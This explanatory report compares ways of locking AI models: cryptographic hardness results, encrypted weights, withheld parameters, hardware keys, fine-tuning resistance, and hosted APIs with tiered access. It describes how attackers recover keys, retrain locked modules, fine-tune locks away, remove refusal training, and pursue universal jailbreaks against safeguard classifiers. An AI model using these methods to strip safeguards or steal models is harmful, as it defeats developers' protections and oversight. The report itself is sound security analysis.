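Song asked whether an efficient algorithm can always learn the score from samples. The counterexample is a distribution called Gaussian pancakes. It is ordinary Gaussian noise in almost every direction, but along one secret direction $u$ the points lie in thin, evenly spaced layers.

If standard assumptions about lattices hold, no efficient algorithm can distinguish pancakes from plain noise. New encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers rely on the same assumptions. In one version of the result, the layers have to be at most $1/(2\sqrt d)$ apart, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. A Stable Diffusion latent has 16,384 dimensions, so the layers would be at most 1/256 apart, or at least about 100 layers per standard deviation of the noise. The layers also can't be exponentially thin, because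 efficient algorithms could then find $u$.

A moderate number of samples contains enough information to identify $u$, but finding it by brute-force search over all directions would take far too long. More samples don't help an efficient algorithm, because it has time to read only a limited number of them.

Once $u$ is known, the score is easy to calculate:

$$\nabla\log P_u(x)=-2\pi x+\frac{T'(\langle x,u\rangle)}{T(\langle x,u\rangle)}\,u$$

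Here $\langle x,u\rangle$ is the position of $x$ along the secret direction, and $T$ compares the layered density at that position with the plain bell curve. The term $-2\pi x$ is the score of plain noise in Song's units.

Song's proof shows that learning this score efficiently would break the lattice assumptions. Someone with an accurate estimate $s$ could evaluate it on plain noise $z$ and measure the average of $\|s(z)+2\pi z\|^2$ at each noise level. The average would be close to zero at every level if the training samples were plain noise, but noticeably larger at some level if they were pancakes. That difference would let the person tell the two distributions apart, which is supposed to be infeasible.

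The direction $u$ would make a poor key, though it looks like a natural one. Song points out that someone without $u$ can generate plain noise and pass every efficient test that doesn't use $u$. Keeping $u$ secret would therefore withhold only a quality that key holders alone could detect. With the Ising models, however, anyone can recognise a bad sample.

Publishing a trained network would also give the key away. In the formula, $s(x)+2\pi x$ is a multiple of $u$, so one evaluation of the exact score at almost any point reveals the secret direction. An attacker with a slightly inaccurate network could average over several points. The hardness result therefore protects the secret only from someone who has samples but not the network.

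### Why the proofs don't cover image and text models

Both proofs depend on distributions with a cryptographic secret built into them. No evidence suggests that photographs of faces have this structure, and free image generators show that people can train models to make good pictures from available data. Song leaves open how to find assumptions that exclude the pancake distributions but still describe realistic data.

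An owner could add a secret by attaching a digital signature to every picture. If $Q$ requires a valid signature, nobody without the signing key can produce good new samples, and the proof is straightforward. But a thief who wants the picture can remove the signature. The signature is the hard part of the sample to make in the Ising construction, but it has nothing to do with what makes a signed picture useful.

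Another difficulty is that picture quality comes in degrees. A signature with one wrong bit is normally worthless, but a flawed picture may still be good enough for the attacker, so a proof for an image model would have to rule out such pictures too.

A published diffusion network already contains most of the sampler. Song builds on a 2023 theorem by Chen and colleagues, which shows that accurate scores at every noise level are enough to sample efficiently from almost any distribution. If an attacker can extract accurate scores from the published weights without the key, no restriction elsewhere in the program can stop them from generating good samples. Language models have the same problem because their next-token probabilities are enough to generate text.

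The parameters of Risteski and Vuong's Ising models give the relative probability of a complete configuration but no efficient way to sample one. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes distributions with a similar gap, where a learner can compute probabilities but cannot feasibly generate samples. Today's image and text models are trained to generate, so their weights don't have this gap.

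### What a practical scheme would need

A proof for a practical lock would first have to specify everything the attacker has, including earlier public versions of the model and any data they could use for fine-tuning. Let $D$ stand for all the material that is already public. The owner could then try to prove that for every efficient attacker $A$ with the locked file $P$, there is an attacker $B$ with similar computing power but no locked file, such that

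$$\Pr[Q(A(P,D))\ge\tau]\le\Pr[Q(B(D))\ge\tau]+\text{negl}(\lambda)$$

In other words, stealing the locked model would hardly help someone make good pictures. This is a fairer requirement than making good pictures impossible, since the owner can't control what people do with public data. Qin and colleagues tested a version of it by comparing a fine-tuned stolen model with a new one, but such an experiment covers only the training methods tried.

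The proof would also need to show how to turn any successful attack into a solution to a well-studied hard problem. That is difficult for a network trained by gradient descent, because nobody designs its individual weights or knows exactly what information they contain. The theorem in *GoodDiffusion* describes when an attacker can recover a static signature, so it doesn't provide such a proof.

Finally, a proof for a locked model would need to let the owner calculate how large the key and the model must be. The signature scheme behind the Ising result involves a similar calculation. A forger who succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ after seeing $q$ signatures on $\ell$-bit messages can be turned into a Diffie–Hellman solver that succeeds with probability about $\varepsilon/(q\sqrt\ell)$. With a million signatures and 256-bit messages, that is about 16 million times smaller than $\varepsilon$,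 so the designer has to choose a larger $p$ to compensate.

Ordinary encryption of the weights already comes with this kind of analysis, but its protection ends when an authorised user decrypts them.

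## How does a key compare with encrypting or withholding the weights?

An owner who wants to stop outsiders from using a model can encrypt the file of weights with a standard cipher. Someone who steals the file without the decryption key cannot use or fine-tune the model. But when a customer runs the model, the computer has to decrypt the weights first, and anyone who copies them at that point can use the complete model without limit.

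### Ordinary encryption

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format for distributing language models with encrypted weights. It extends Safetensors, a popular format for publishing model weights. A model consists of many tables of numbers, called tensors, and the format encrypts each one with its own random key. A master key then encrypts all the tensor keys. The list of tensor names and sizes stays readable, so existing software can still load one tensor at a time, and a digital signature reveals any tampering with that list. The owner can put the file on a public website and give the master key only to customers.

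The file can also contain rules about who may have the key, and a key server checks these rules before releasing the key. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the file but no keys, and they leave the security of the key server out of scope. Their threat model also doesn't cover a customer who decrypts the weights properly and then saves them in an ordinary file, which would be easy because customers need only standard Python software to decrypt and run the model.

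Phone makers that encrypt models keep the decryption key from the user. Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* tells developers to add a setting that encrypts the model when they build the app. According to *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the phone fetches the key when the app first loads the model, which requires a network connection, and then stores it securely on the device. Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model* describes a service that checks the app's identity and version before getting the key from a protected part of the phone. Encryption makes the weights harder to copy, but the phone still has to decrypt them to use them.

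Homomorphic encryption avoids that step by computing on encrypted numbers, but it is far too slow for large models. Zhu and colleagues note that a single pass through a model with about 100 million parameters takes several minutes, and a language model makes one pass for every token it generates.

### What a key-gated model adds

A key-gated model can give a preview from the same file that holds the full version, whereas an encrypted model produces no output without the key. But an owner could get much the same result by publishing a small free model alongside an encrypted, better one. That would mean two files instead of one, but the free file wouldn't contain the paid abilities for an attacker to extract.

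Encryption also allows a separate key for each customer, because the owner can encrypt the master key separately for each of them. All the customers would then decrypt identical weights, so nobody could trace a leaked copy to a particular customer. The audio decoder of Singh and colleagues makes tracing easier because it hides the user's key in the sound. However, an owner could also watermark each customer's copy before encrypting it, which doesn't require a key-gated model.

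A key would add the most by protecting a model while it runs. A static key offers little such protection, because a thief who breaks into a customer's computer will probably find the key along with the model. The key has to be kept somewhere the thief can't reach, such as the signature service in *GoodDiffusion* or a tamper-proof chip.

An owner can both encrypt a model's weights and lock its high-quality outputs with a secret key. Encryption would protect the stored file, and the lock would still hinder a thief who gets the decrypted weights.

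### Withholding a few parameters

Instead of encrypting everything, an owner can remove a small, important part of the model and treat it as the key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* does this with a system called AdaLoc. In each layer, AdaLoc adds up the absolute values of every neuron's weights and selects the 5% of neurons with the largest totals. If $S$ is the set of their weights, the locked model is

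$$\theta_i^{\text{locked}}=\begin{cases}0 & i\in S\\ \theta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Unlocking writes the original values back. The key also lists their positions, but these aren't really secret because anyone can look for the zeros, so all the protection comes from the missing values.

Large weights make a good key because they strongly affect the output. They also tend to change most during further training, so an owner can update the model by training only the weights in $S$ and freezing the rest. Despite the paper's title, each update does produce new key values, which customers need, but they can keep the other 95% of the file. The owner doesn't have to choose a new set of weights to lock or distribute the whole model again.

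The researchers locked an image classifier trained on handwritten digits, then updated it for harder tasks. They compared AdaLoc with three older locks that also store the true values of selected weights:

| Task | AdaLoc, with key | AdaLoc, without key | Older locks, without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 classes) | 92.6% | 10.0% | 81.7–90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 91.3% | 10.0% | 80.1–93.4% |
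| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 88.9% | 1.0% | 76.3–87.0% |

The older locks fail because the update changes the public weights, which then work without the key. AdaLoc puts everything new into the key, so its public file is the same before and after the update. That file can't contain anything about the new task, so a score no better than guessing is expected. The method protects whatever the owner adds after locking, but the score doesn't show how well the zeros protect what the model could already do.

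Two other tests address that. Removing the key lowered the accuracy of a vision model trained on CIFAR-100 from 81.4% to 1.2%, and that of a language model that sorts news into four topics from 87.2% to 25.3%. The paper's theorem about removing the key is weaker evidence. It shows that locking a fraction $\alpha$ of the weights in each of $L$ layers multiplies the main term in a limit on the output's variance by at most $(1-\alpha)^L$, which is 0.54 for 12 layers and 5% of the weights. Even a much smaller variance wouldn't necessarily make a classifier wrong, because halving all its scores leaves the same class on top.

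The researchers also fine-tuned the locked model with up to 20% of the training data. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 recovered to only 6.1% at best. The two ten-class tasks did a little better, with a maximum of 26.6% for CIFAR-10 and 28.3% for Fashion-MNIST. These results are suspiciously low. For Fashion-MNIST, 20% of the data is 12,000 labelled pictures, and a simple classifier trained from scratch on that many would normally score above 80%, so the attack probably went badly. The paper doesn't compare the attack with a new model trained on the same data.

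All the tests used classifiers, and the paper names generative models as future work. One practical problem with generative models is the size of the key. According to the paper, devices typically have about 10 megabytes of secure memory. In a language model with 8 billion parameters, 5% of the parameters would be 400 million numbers, or 800 megabytes at two bytes each. If the owner restores the missing values in ordinary memory instead, a thief can copy the unlocked model from there, just as with encryption.

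### A key inside the chip

*LLA* keeps the published weights locked while the model runs, and a special circuit in the accelerator chip corrects for the lock during the calculation. This is meant to prevent an unlocked copy from ever being in memory.

A language model is a stack of similar blocks. Each block contains a feed-forward module, which expands a token's list of numbers, transforms it and shrinks it again. LLA locks one of these modules by shuffling some of the numbers in the middle. If $X$ is the module's input, $\sigma$ the transformation and $W_1$ and $W_2$ the published weights, the chip computes

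$$Y=\sigma(XW_1)\,R\,K\,W_2$$

$K$ is the secret shuffle. The owner has built the reverse shuffle into $W_2$, so the two cancel on a chip with the right key. With any other key, $W_2$ receives its inputs in the wrong order.

Shuffling randomly chosen neurons would do little damage, because large language models tolerate many small changes. LLA therefore looks for outliers, a few unusually large values that the model depends on heavily, and traces them back to the neurons that contribute most to them. $R$ is a public rotation that mixes the chosen values so each part of the key has a similar effect. Without $R$, some random keys still gave fairly good results because they happened to leave the most important neurons in place.

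The circuit shuffles the values in groups of 16. It passes each group through 56 switches, and each key bit determines whether one switch swaps its two inputs. Locking 2,048 neurons takes 128 groups and therefore 7,168 key bits. Different switch settings can produce the same shuffle, so there are only $(16!)^{128}$, or about $2^{5664}$, possible shuffles, which is still far too many to guess. The lock adds less than 0.1% to the computation at this size.

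In tests on four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, random wrong keys made every model unusable. An older locking method, which flips the signs of some values, usually damaged them only slightly.

The researchers then attacked the lock with access to a working copy. The attacker can send the copy any text, see the scores it gives to each token and look for a key that makes the stolen model behave the same way. The more successful of two methods replaces the shuffle with a grid of adjustable numbers, improves them by gradient descent and rounds the result to a proper shuffle. With 256 locked neurons, it put up to 86% of them in the right place. With 8,192, it placed at most 38% correctly, and the models still performed well below the original. The sign-flipping lock was much easier to break, and on one model the attacker recovered the entire key. But each attack was limited to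 two hours on a workstation with one graphics card, which is very little for a thief who wants a valuable model.

A thief may not need the key. The researchers acknowledge that someone with enough computing power could train a replacement for the whole locked module, and the amount needed could be fairly small. In one of the 8-billion-parameter models, the locked module has about 134 million parameters, less than 2% of the total. The thief could freeze the rest of the model, which already works, and train a new module to match the outputs of a working copy. The researchers didn't test this attack.

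LLA also assumes that the attacker can't read the key from the chip or run other models on it. The second condition is necessary because someone who could send chosen numbers through the circuit could see where each one came out. The chip also has to keep the shuffled numbers private during normal use, because anyone who could read them could calculate the unshuffled numbers from the published weights and compare the two.

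Customers would need chips with the new circuit. The researchers suggest that one activated chip could serve as a licence for all of an owner's current and future models. This is convenient, but if many chips share a key, a thief who extracts it from one chip can unlock every model the others can. The owner could instead prepare a different file for each chip. This would take little computation, because changing the key only rearranges part of $W_2$ and needs no training.

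### Weights that anyone can run but few can change

Some researchers also use the term "model locking" for a different goal. The owner publishes a model that anyone can use without a key, but tries to make it hard to fine-tune, for example to keep people from training away its restrictions.

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, define this kind of lock by comparing the original model $f$ with the published one, $g$. If $\mathcal L$ is the loss on a task, and $C(f\to p)$ is the cheapest way to train $f$ to performance $p$, the lock must satisfy

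$$\mathcal L(g)<\mathcal L(f)+\varepsilon,\qquad C(g\to p)\ge\kappa\,C(f\to p)$$

The first condition is that locking does little harm to the model. In the second, $\kappa$ is the locking factor, and a factor of 10 means that adapting the locked model takes at least ten times as many GPU-hours. The attacker has all the weights and knows how the lock works.

No lock of this kind can make an attacker's costs unlimited, because the attacker can always train an ordinary model on the locked model's outputs and then fine-tune the copy. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that copying a model this way costs about as much as training a comparable one from scratch, so they only try to stop attackers with much smaller budgets. The same limit applies to key-gated models whenever an attacker can collect enough good outputs.

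Their method relies on a difference between running a network and training it. A computer that runs a network can discard each layer's result once it has calculated the next. To train the network, it has to keep those results or calculate them again. Sakamoto and colleagues replace each feed-forward module with a chain of about 140 thin layers:

$$h_{i+1}=h_i+\alpha_i\,U_i\,\sigma\big(V_i\,\text{norm}(h_i)\big)$$

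In the smallest model, $V_i$ reduces 1,024 numbers to 32 and $U_i$ expands them again. The chain has about as many parameters as the module it replaces, but training involves many more intermediate results. The owner first trains each chain to imitate its module, then trains all the chains together to match the original model's token probabilities.

Sakamoto and colleagues locked Qwen3-0.6B, a small public language model, and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text. The locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the unlocked model to reach the same loss, and it never matched the unlocked model's best result. Recalculating the intermediate results raises the computation needed to 6.4 times that of the unlocked model. The measured running time was 109 times as long, but the researchers say this overstates the difference because it includes slow code that an owner could replace. For a model with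 1.7 billion parameters, the locked version needed 13.3 times as much computation.

The effect depends on the task and the model. With models that the researchers had trained themselves, the locked versions needed only 3.1 to 4.2 times as much computation as the unlocked ones on Wikipedia text. When the researchers trained these models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the locked versions needed about the same number of steps as the unlocked ones, though each step still took much longer.

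The poorer result seems to come from replacing the original modules at all, since a version with a single new layer in place of each chain levelled off at about the same loss as the version with the deepest chains. Deeper chains make each training step slower and increase the memory it needs.

The lock also reduces quality. On a general-knowledge test, Qwen3-0.6B fell from 40.3% to 36.8%, and the 8-billion-parameter version fell from 73.0% to 58.1%. The second loss would be hard to accept in a commercial model. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute such losses partly to using text that differed from Qwen3's original training data and partly to training the large model too little during locking. Their own models lost much less on most tests, but they scored close to guessing on the general-knowledge test even before locking, so they can't be used to test this explanation. With the deepest chains,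 the 8-billion-parameter model also took 2.35 times as long to process texts of 1,024 tokens and 1.22 times as long for 32,768 tokens.

An attacker can also reverse the process by training ordinary modules to imitate the chains. For Qwen3-0.6B, this took slightly more computation than the locking itself and about 50 times as much as an ordinary fine-tuning run. That makes little sense for one job, but a group that recovers an ordinary model can use it for any number of jobs, or publish it so that nobody else has to repeat the process. Honest users who want to fine-tune the model need as much computation as attackers do.

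This kind of lock might help a key-gated model, since fine-tuning is the attack that most clearly defeats *GoodDiffusion*. But 50 to 200 short rounds of fine-tuning were enough to unlock that model, and making each round take six times as much work wouldn't deter a serious thief.

### Comparing methods for published models

Unlike a hosted service, all five approaches below let customers run the model on their own machines. Customers can therefore use it offline, which makes access difficult to revoke.

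| Method | What the owner publishes | What a thief gets | Cost to authorised users | Offline use | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler key (Tanaka and Nakamura) | All the weights | Noise with a random key; nobody has reported guided searches or fine-tuning | Unknown, as there is no unlocked model for comparison | Yes | New training and a new release; old copies still accept the old key |
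| Full encryption (Zhu and colleagues) | Encrypted weights | Nothing usable from the file; the whole model from a decrypted copy | Decryption when the model loads | Yes, if the device stores the key | The key server can refuse new requests; decrypted copies still work |
| Parameter lock (*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*) | About 95% of the weights | A classifier that guesses; at most 28% accuracy after a weak fine-tuning attack | From a small gain to an 8-point loss of accuracy after updates; secure storage for a large key | Yes | The owner can withhold the next update; the old version still works |
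| Hardware key (*LLA*) | All the weights, with one module locked | Unusable text; perhaps a working model after retraining that module | A special chip; under 0.1% more computation with a 7,168-bit key | Yes | New files can use a new key; activated chips still run old ones |
| Fine-tuning resistance (Sakamoto and colleagues) | A complete working model | The same model as everyone else, at a higher cost to adapt | Lower test scores, slower output and expensive fine-tuning | Yes | None, as there is no key |

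## How does a key compare with keeping the model behind an API?

Instead of publishing the model, an owner can run it on their own servers and let customers send requests and receive outputs through an application programming interface (API). This gives the owner more control than any key gives over a downloaded copy, but customers depend on the owner for as long as they use the model.

### What a host can do

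The host of a model behind an API can identify its users, limit how much they request, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once somebody downloads a model, its developer loses all these powers over that copy.

Suppose a customer finds a prompt that gets past one of the model's restrictions. A developer who keeps the model behind an API may notice the prompt in the logs, close the account and block the prompt for everyone else. A developer who lets people download the model may never hear about the prompt, and even then can only release a corrected version that people are free to ignore.

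Anthropic relied on this advantage when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, and a weaker model answers those requests. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests) in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it tries to make attacks slow and costly enough to catch before people use them widely. It also deliberately made the classifiers too strict at launch and planned to relax them later. Neither plan would work for a model that people had already downloaded.

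Hosting doesn't stop customers from training a rival model on the outputs, and it protects the weights only until somebody steals or leaks them. In 2022, Stable Diffusion's developer began by hosting the model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

### What users give up

Users of a hosted model have to send it their data. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor safety. It is preparing an alternative that monitors records stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Customers would have more control over the records, but they would still have to send their prompts to a model that Anthropic runs.

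Users also can't work offline, and can adapt the model only in ways the host allows. Toh and Jain list reproducible research and fine-tuning for neglected languages among the benefits of open weights. Researchers can't reproduce an experiment on a hosted model after the host retires the model. OpenAI, for example, plans to remove one of its cybersecurity models from its API in February 2027.

The host, or a government with power over it, can also cut users off without warning. In mid-June 2026, the US government banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide. It first restored Mythos 5 to a small group, then brought back Fable 5 about two weeks after the ban. A downloaded copy would have kept running, even if it was illegal to use.

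### Degrees of release

An API is only one of several ways to release a model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels, from secrecy to full openness:

| Level | What outsiders get | Early example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's Imagen |
| Staged | More access over time | GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
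| Hosted | A website or chat program | Midjourney |
| API | Programmed requests, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT |
| Fully open | Weights, code and training data | GPT-J |

A developer can separately choose to restrict access to approved people, whether the model is hosted, available through an API or downloadable. Solaiman considers this restriction unreliable for downloads because an approved researcher can send the weights to a colleague, though it still makes sharing harder.

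A key-gated model can combine two levels of access. The public form of El Feghali and colleagues' language model can be downloaded, but only people with the key can use the private form. With *GoodDiffusion*, the customer downloads the weights but gets each signature through something like an API.

Toh and Jain's September 2026 proposal cites Solaiman's levels but uses its own three tiers, which are based on a model's purpose and risk rather than how the developer releases it. Tier 1 is for learning, and its models can have open weights. Tier 2 is for research and development, with registration and other controls that increase with the model's abilities. Tier 3 contains the most capable models, which only vetted organisations can use, with identity checks and records.

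They assess a model's capability ($C$), its autonomy ($A$), the possible consequences in its field ($D$), and its intended use and safety record ($S$). Each assessment suggests a tier, and the highest one applies:

$$T=\max\{T_C,\,T_A,\,T_D,\,T_S\}$$

A tutoring program with modest general abilities could therefore be placed in Tier 3 if it could acquire resources and start other agents without supervision. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to certify these decisions. They acknowledge that restricting the strongest models concentrates power and that some developers will publish theirs anyway.

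Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) are more open to downloads. In *Beyond the Binary*, they propose that approved researchers could download some high-risk models through programmes like those for medical databases, while others would use the models in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. They also mention encryption that would let only key holders modify a model, but say such methods are at an early stage. A static key would add little protection to their restricted downloads, since a researcher who passed on the weights could pass on the key too.

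### Who can use the strongest models in 2026?

AI companies already use tiered access for cybersecurity, because the abilities that help people repair software can also help criminals attack it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI chose wider access with identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By November, Anthropic was offering one underlying model in two forms. Everyone could use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, but organisations had to apply to use Mythos 5.2.

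Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak programme now have these tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What approval allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking software flaws | Identity or business verification |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks to test security | Up to 75 users |
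| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations | Tests on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; joint review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models | Individuals need a physical security key to log in |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised cybersecurity models | Separate approval, and another for GPT-6 Cyber |

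The physical security key proves who is logging in and has no effect on how the model generates text. Both programmes are ordinary API gating with unusually thorough checks. OpenAI says buying its services doesn't guarantee approval, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its discretion if it sees policy violations.

The US government also influences who gets access, under rules it hasn't published. An executive order of 2 June told three agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The law firm Alston & Bird says the order disclaims any authority to require licences. But later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a limited group the government had vetted. RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default.

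In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, but a White House official denied that it approves companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The administration reportedly completed its framework in August. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models it covered and whether companies could still share them with foreign governments.

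This is quite different from Toh and Jain's proposal, in which an independent body would publish its criteria. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that treating access as a security matter leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say.

### Where keys and hosting meet

If a downloaded model needs a fresh signature for each input, its owner regains some of a host's powers. This table assumes that nobody has removed the lock:

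| | Hosted model | Download with signature service | Download with static key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner can identify users and limit requests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Owner can see inputs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Owner can revoke access | Yes | For new inputs | No |
| Owner can update safeguards | Yes | Only the checks before signing | No |
| User can work offline | No | Only on inputs with signatures | Yes |
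| User can inspect the weights | No | Yes | Yes |

Customers who run the model themselves but rely on a signature service have less privacy than they might expect. In *GoodDiffusion*, the owner receives every picture a customer wants to restore and has the same model, so the owner could probably roughly reproduce the customer's result. Compared with an API, the owner mainly saves on computing, but risks someone fine-tuning the downloaded copy until it no longer needs signatures.

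A key may seem unnecessary when the provider keeps the model and adds the key itself. In Fangming Shi and colleagues' scheme, the server could instead use its subscription check to decide whether to blur a picture before sending it. A user who has only a prompt box would see much the same result.

The built-in gate helps if a request gets past that check. For example, a badly configured internal program might send prompts straight to the model. Without the special words, it would get a black picture, whereas an ordinary model would give it a clear one. The gate also stops the server from creating a clear picture for a trial user, so an intruder can't find one in temporary storage.

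The gate could also hinder a thief who copies the weights, although this particular gate would be easy to bypass. A stronger one might be worth having for a model like Anthropic's Fable. Fable's classifiers are separate from the model, so a thief who copied only the model's weights would presumably not get them. The model might still refuse some requests because of its training, but Toh and Jain cite a case in which researchers removed such training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. A lock in the weights would help only if it were much harder to remove than this training.

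### Offline licences and free previews

A film studio might want to use an image model offline so that its unreleased designs never leave the building. It then can't use a hosted model or a signature service. The best fit is an encrypted download with a different watermark in each customer's copy, backed by a contract. The model's owner knows who the studio is and can sue if the watermark shows that the studio's copy leaked. Once the studio has decrypted the weights, it can also fine-tune the model on its own characters.

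A static key would add a small obstacle for an employee who copied the weights but not the key. A key inside a chip would protect the model better while it runs, but *LLA* tested that approach only on language models, and the studio would have to buy special hardware.

A service that offers free previews should host the model and use an ordinary permission check. It can generate a picture, send a blurred or much smaller copy, and release the original after payment. The customer then gets exactly the picture they previewed. In the prompt-word scheme, full access adds watermark words to the prompt, so generating the picture again could change it slightly.

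Blurring on the server also works with any image model and needs no retraining, so the provider can easily switch to a better model. The provider can limit how many previews each account receives and watermark both the previews and the paid images. A built-in gate would add extra protection against mistakes on the server, but a small provider would probably benefit more from securing the server itself.

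### A model with a dangerous ability

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The developer could host it for vetted users, or publish the weights with the dangerous ability locked and give those users the key.

The best argument for hosting is that the developer can correct a mistake. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can block it and close the accounts that used it. If someone breaks a published lock, they can upload an unlocked copy for everyone else to use. A published lock therefore has to withstand every attacker who downloads the model, for as long as the ability remains dangerous. The existing evidence is far too weak to count on that. A few good examples often unlocked Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models, and El Feghali and colleagues tested their more promising design only on small models with harmless private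 abilities.

The best argument for publishing the model is that defenders need a tool that nobody can take away. A hospital under attack may have lost its internet connection, and a power company may not want to send details of its weaknesses to an outside server. The June suspension included Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released for cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. With a downloaded copy and a static key, they could have kept using it. Publishing would also make defenders less dependent on a few companies and an unpublished government framework.

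Restricting access may also encourage rivals to build open models that nobody controls, as an article in Lawfare argues about US controls on chips and AI models. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, the share of traffic going to Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. But those models are also much cheaper, so the figures don't show how much the restrictions contributed. If free models will soon have the same ability, keeping a model behind an API only delays the spread of that ability, though even a few months could give defenders time to fix many of the flaws that attackers would use.

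Hosting is the better choice at present, because a lock on a published model can't be repaired if it fails, and the developer can reduce defenders' dependence on a host in other ways. It could promise notice before suspending access, arrange for more than one company to host the model, or install copies on secure hardware at a few critical organisations. It could also publish a separate model that never learned the dangerous skill, which would give everyone else most of the benefits of open weights. A lock inside the hosted model could still be useful against theft if it didn't make the model noticeably worse for defenders.
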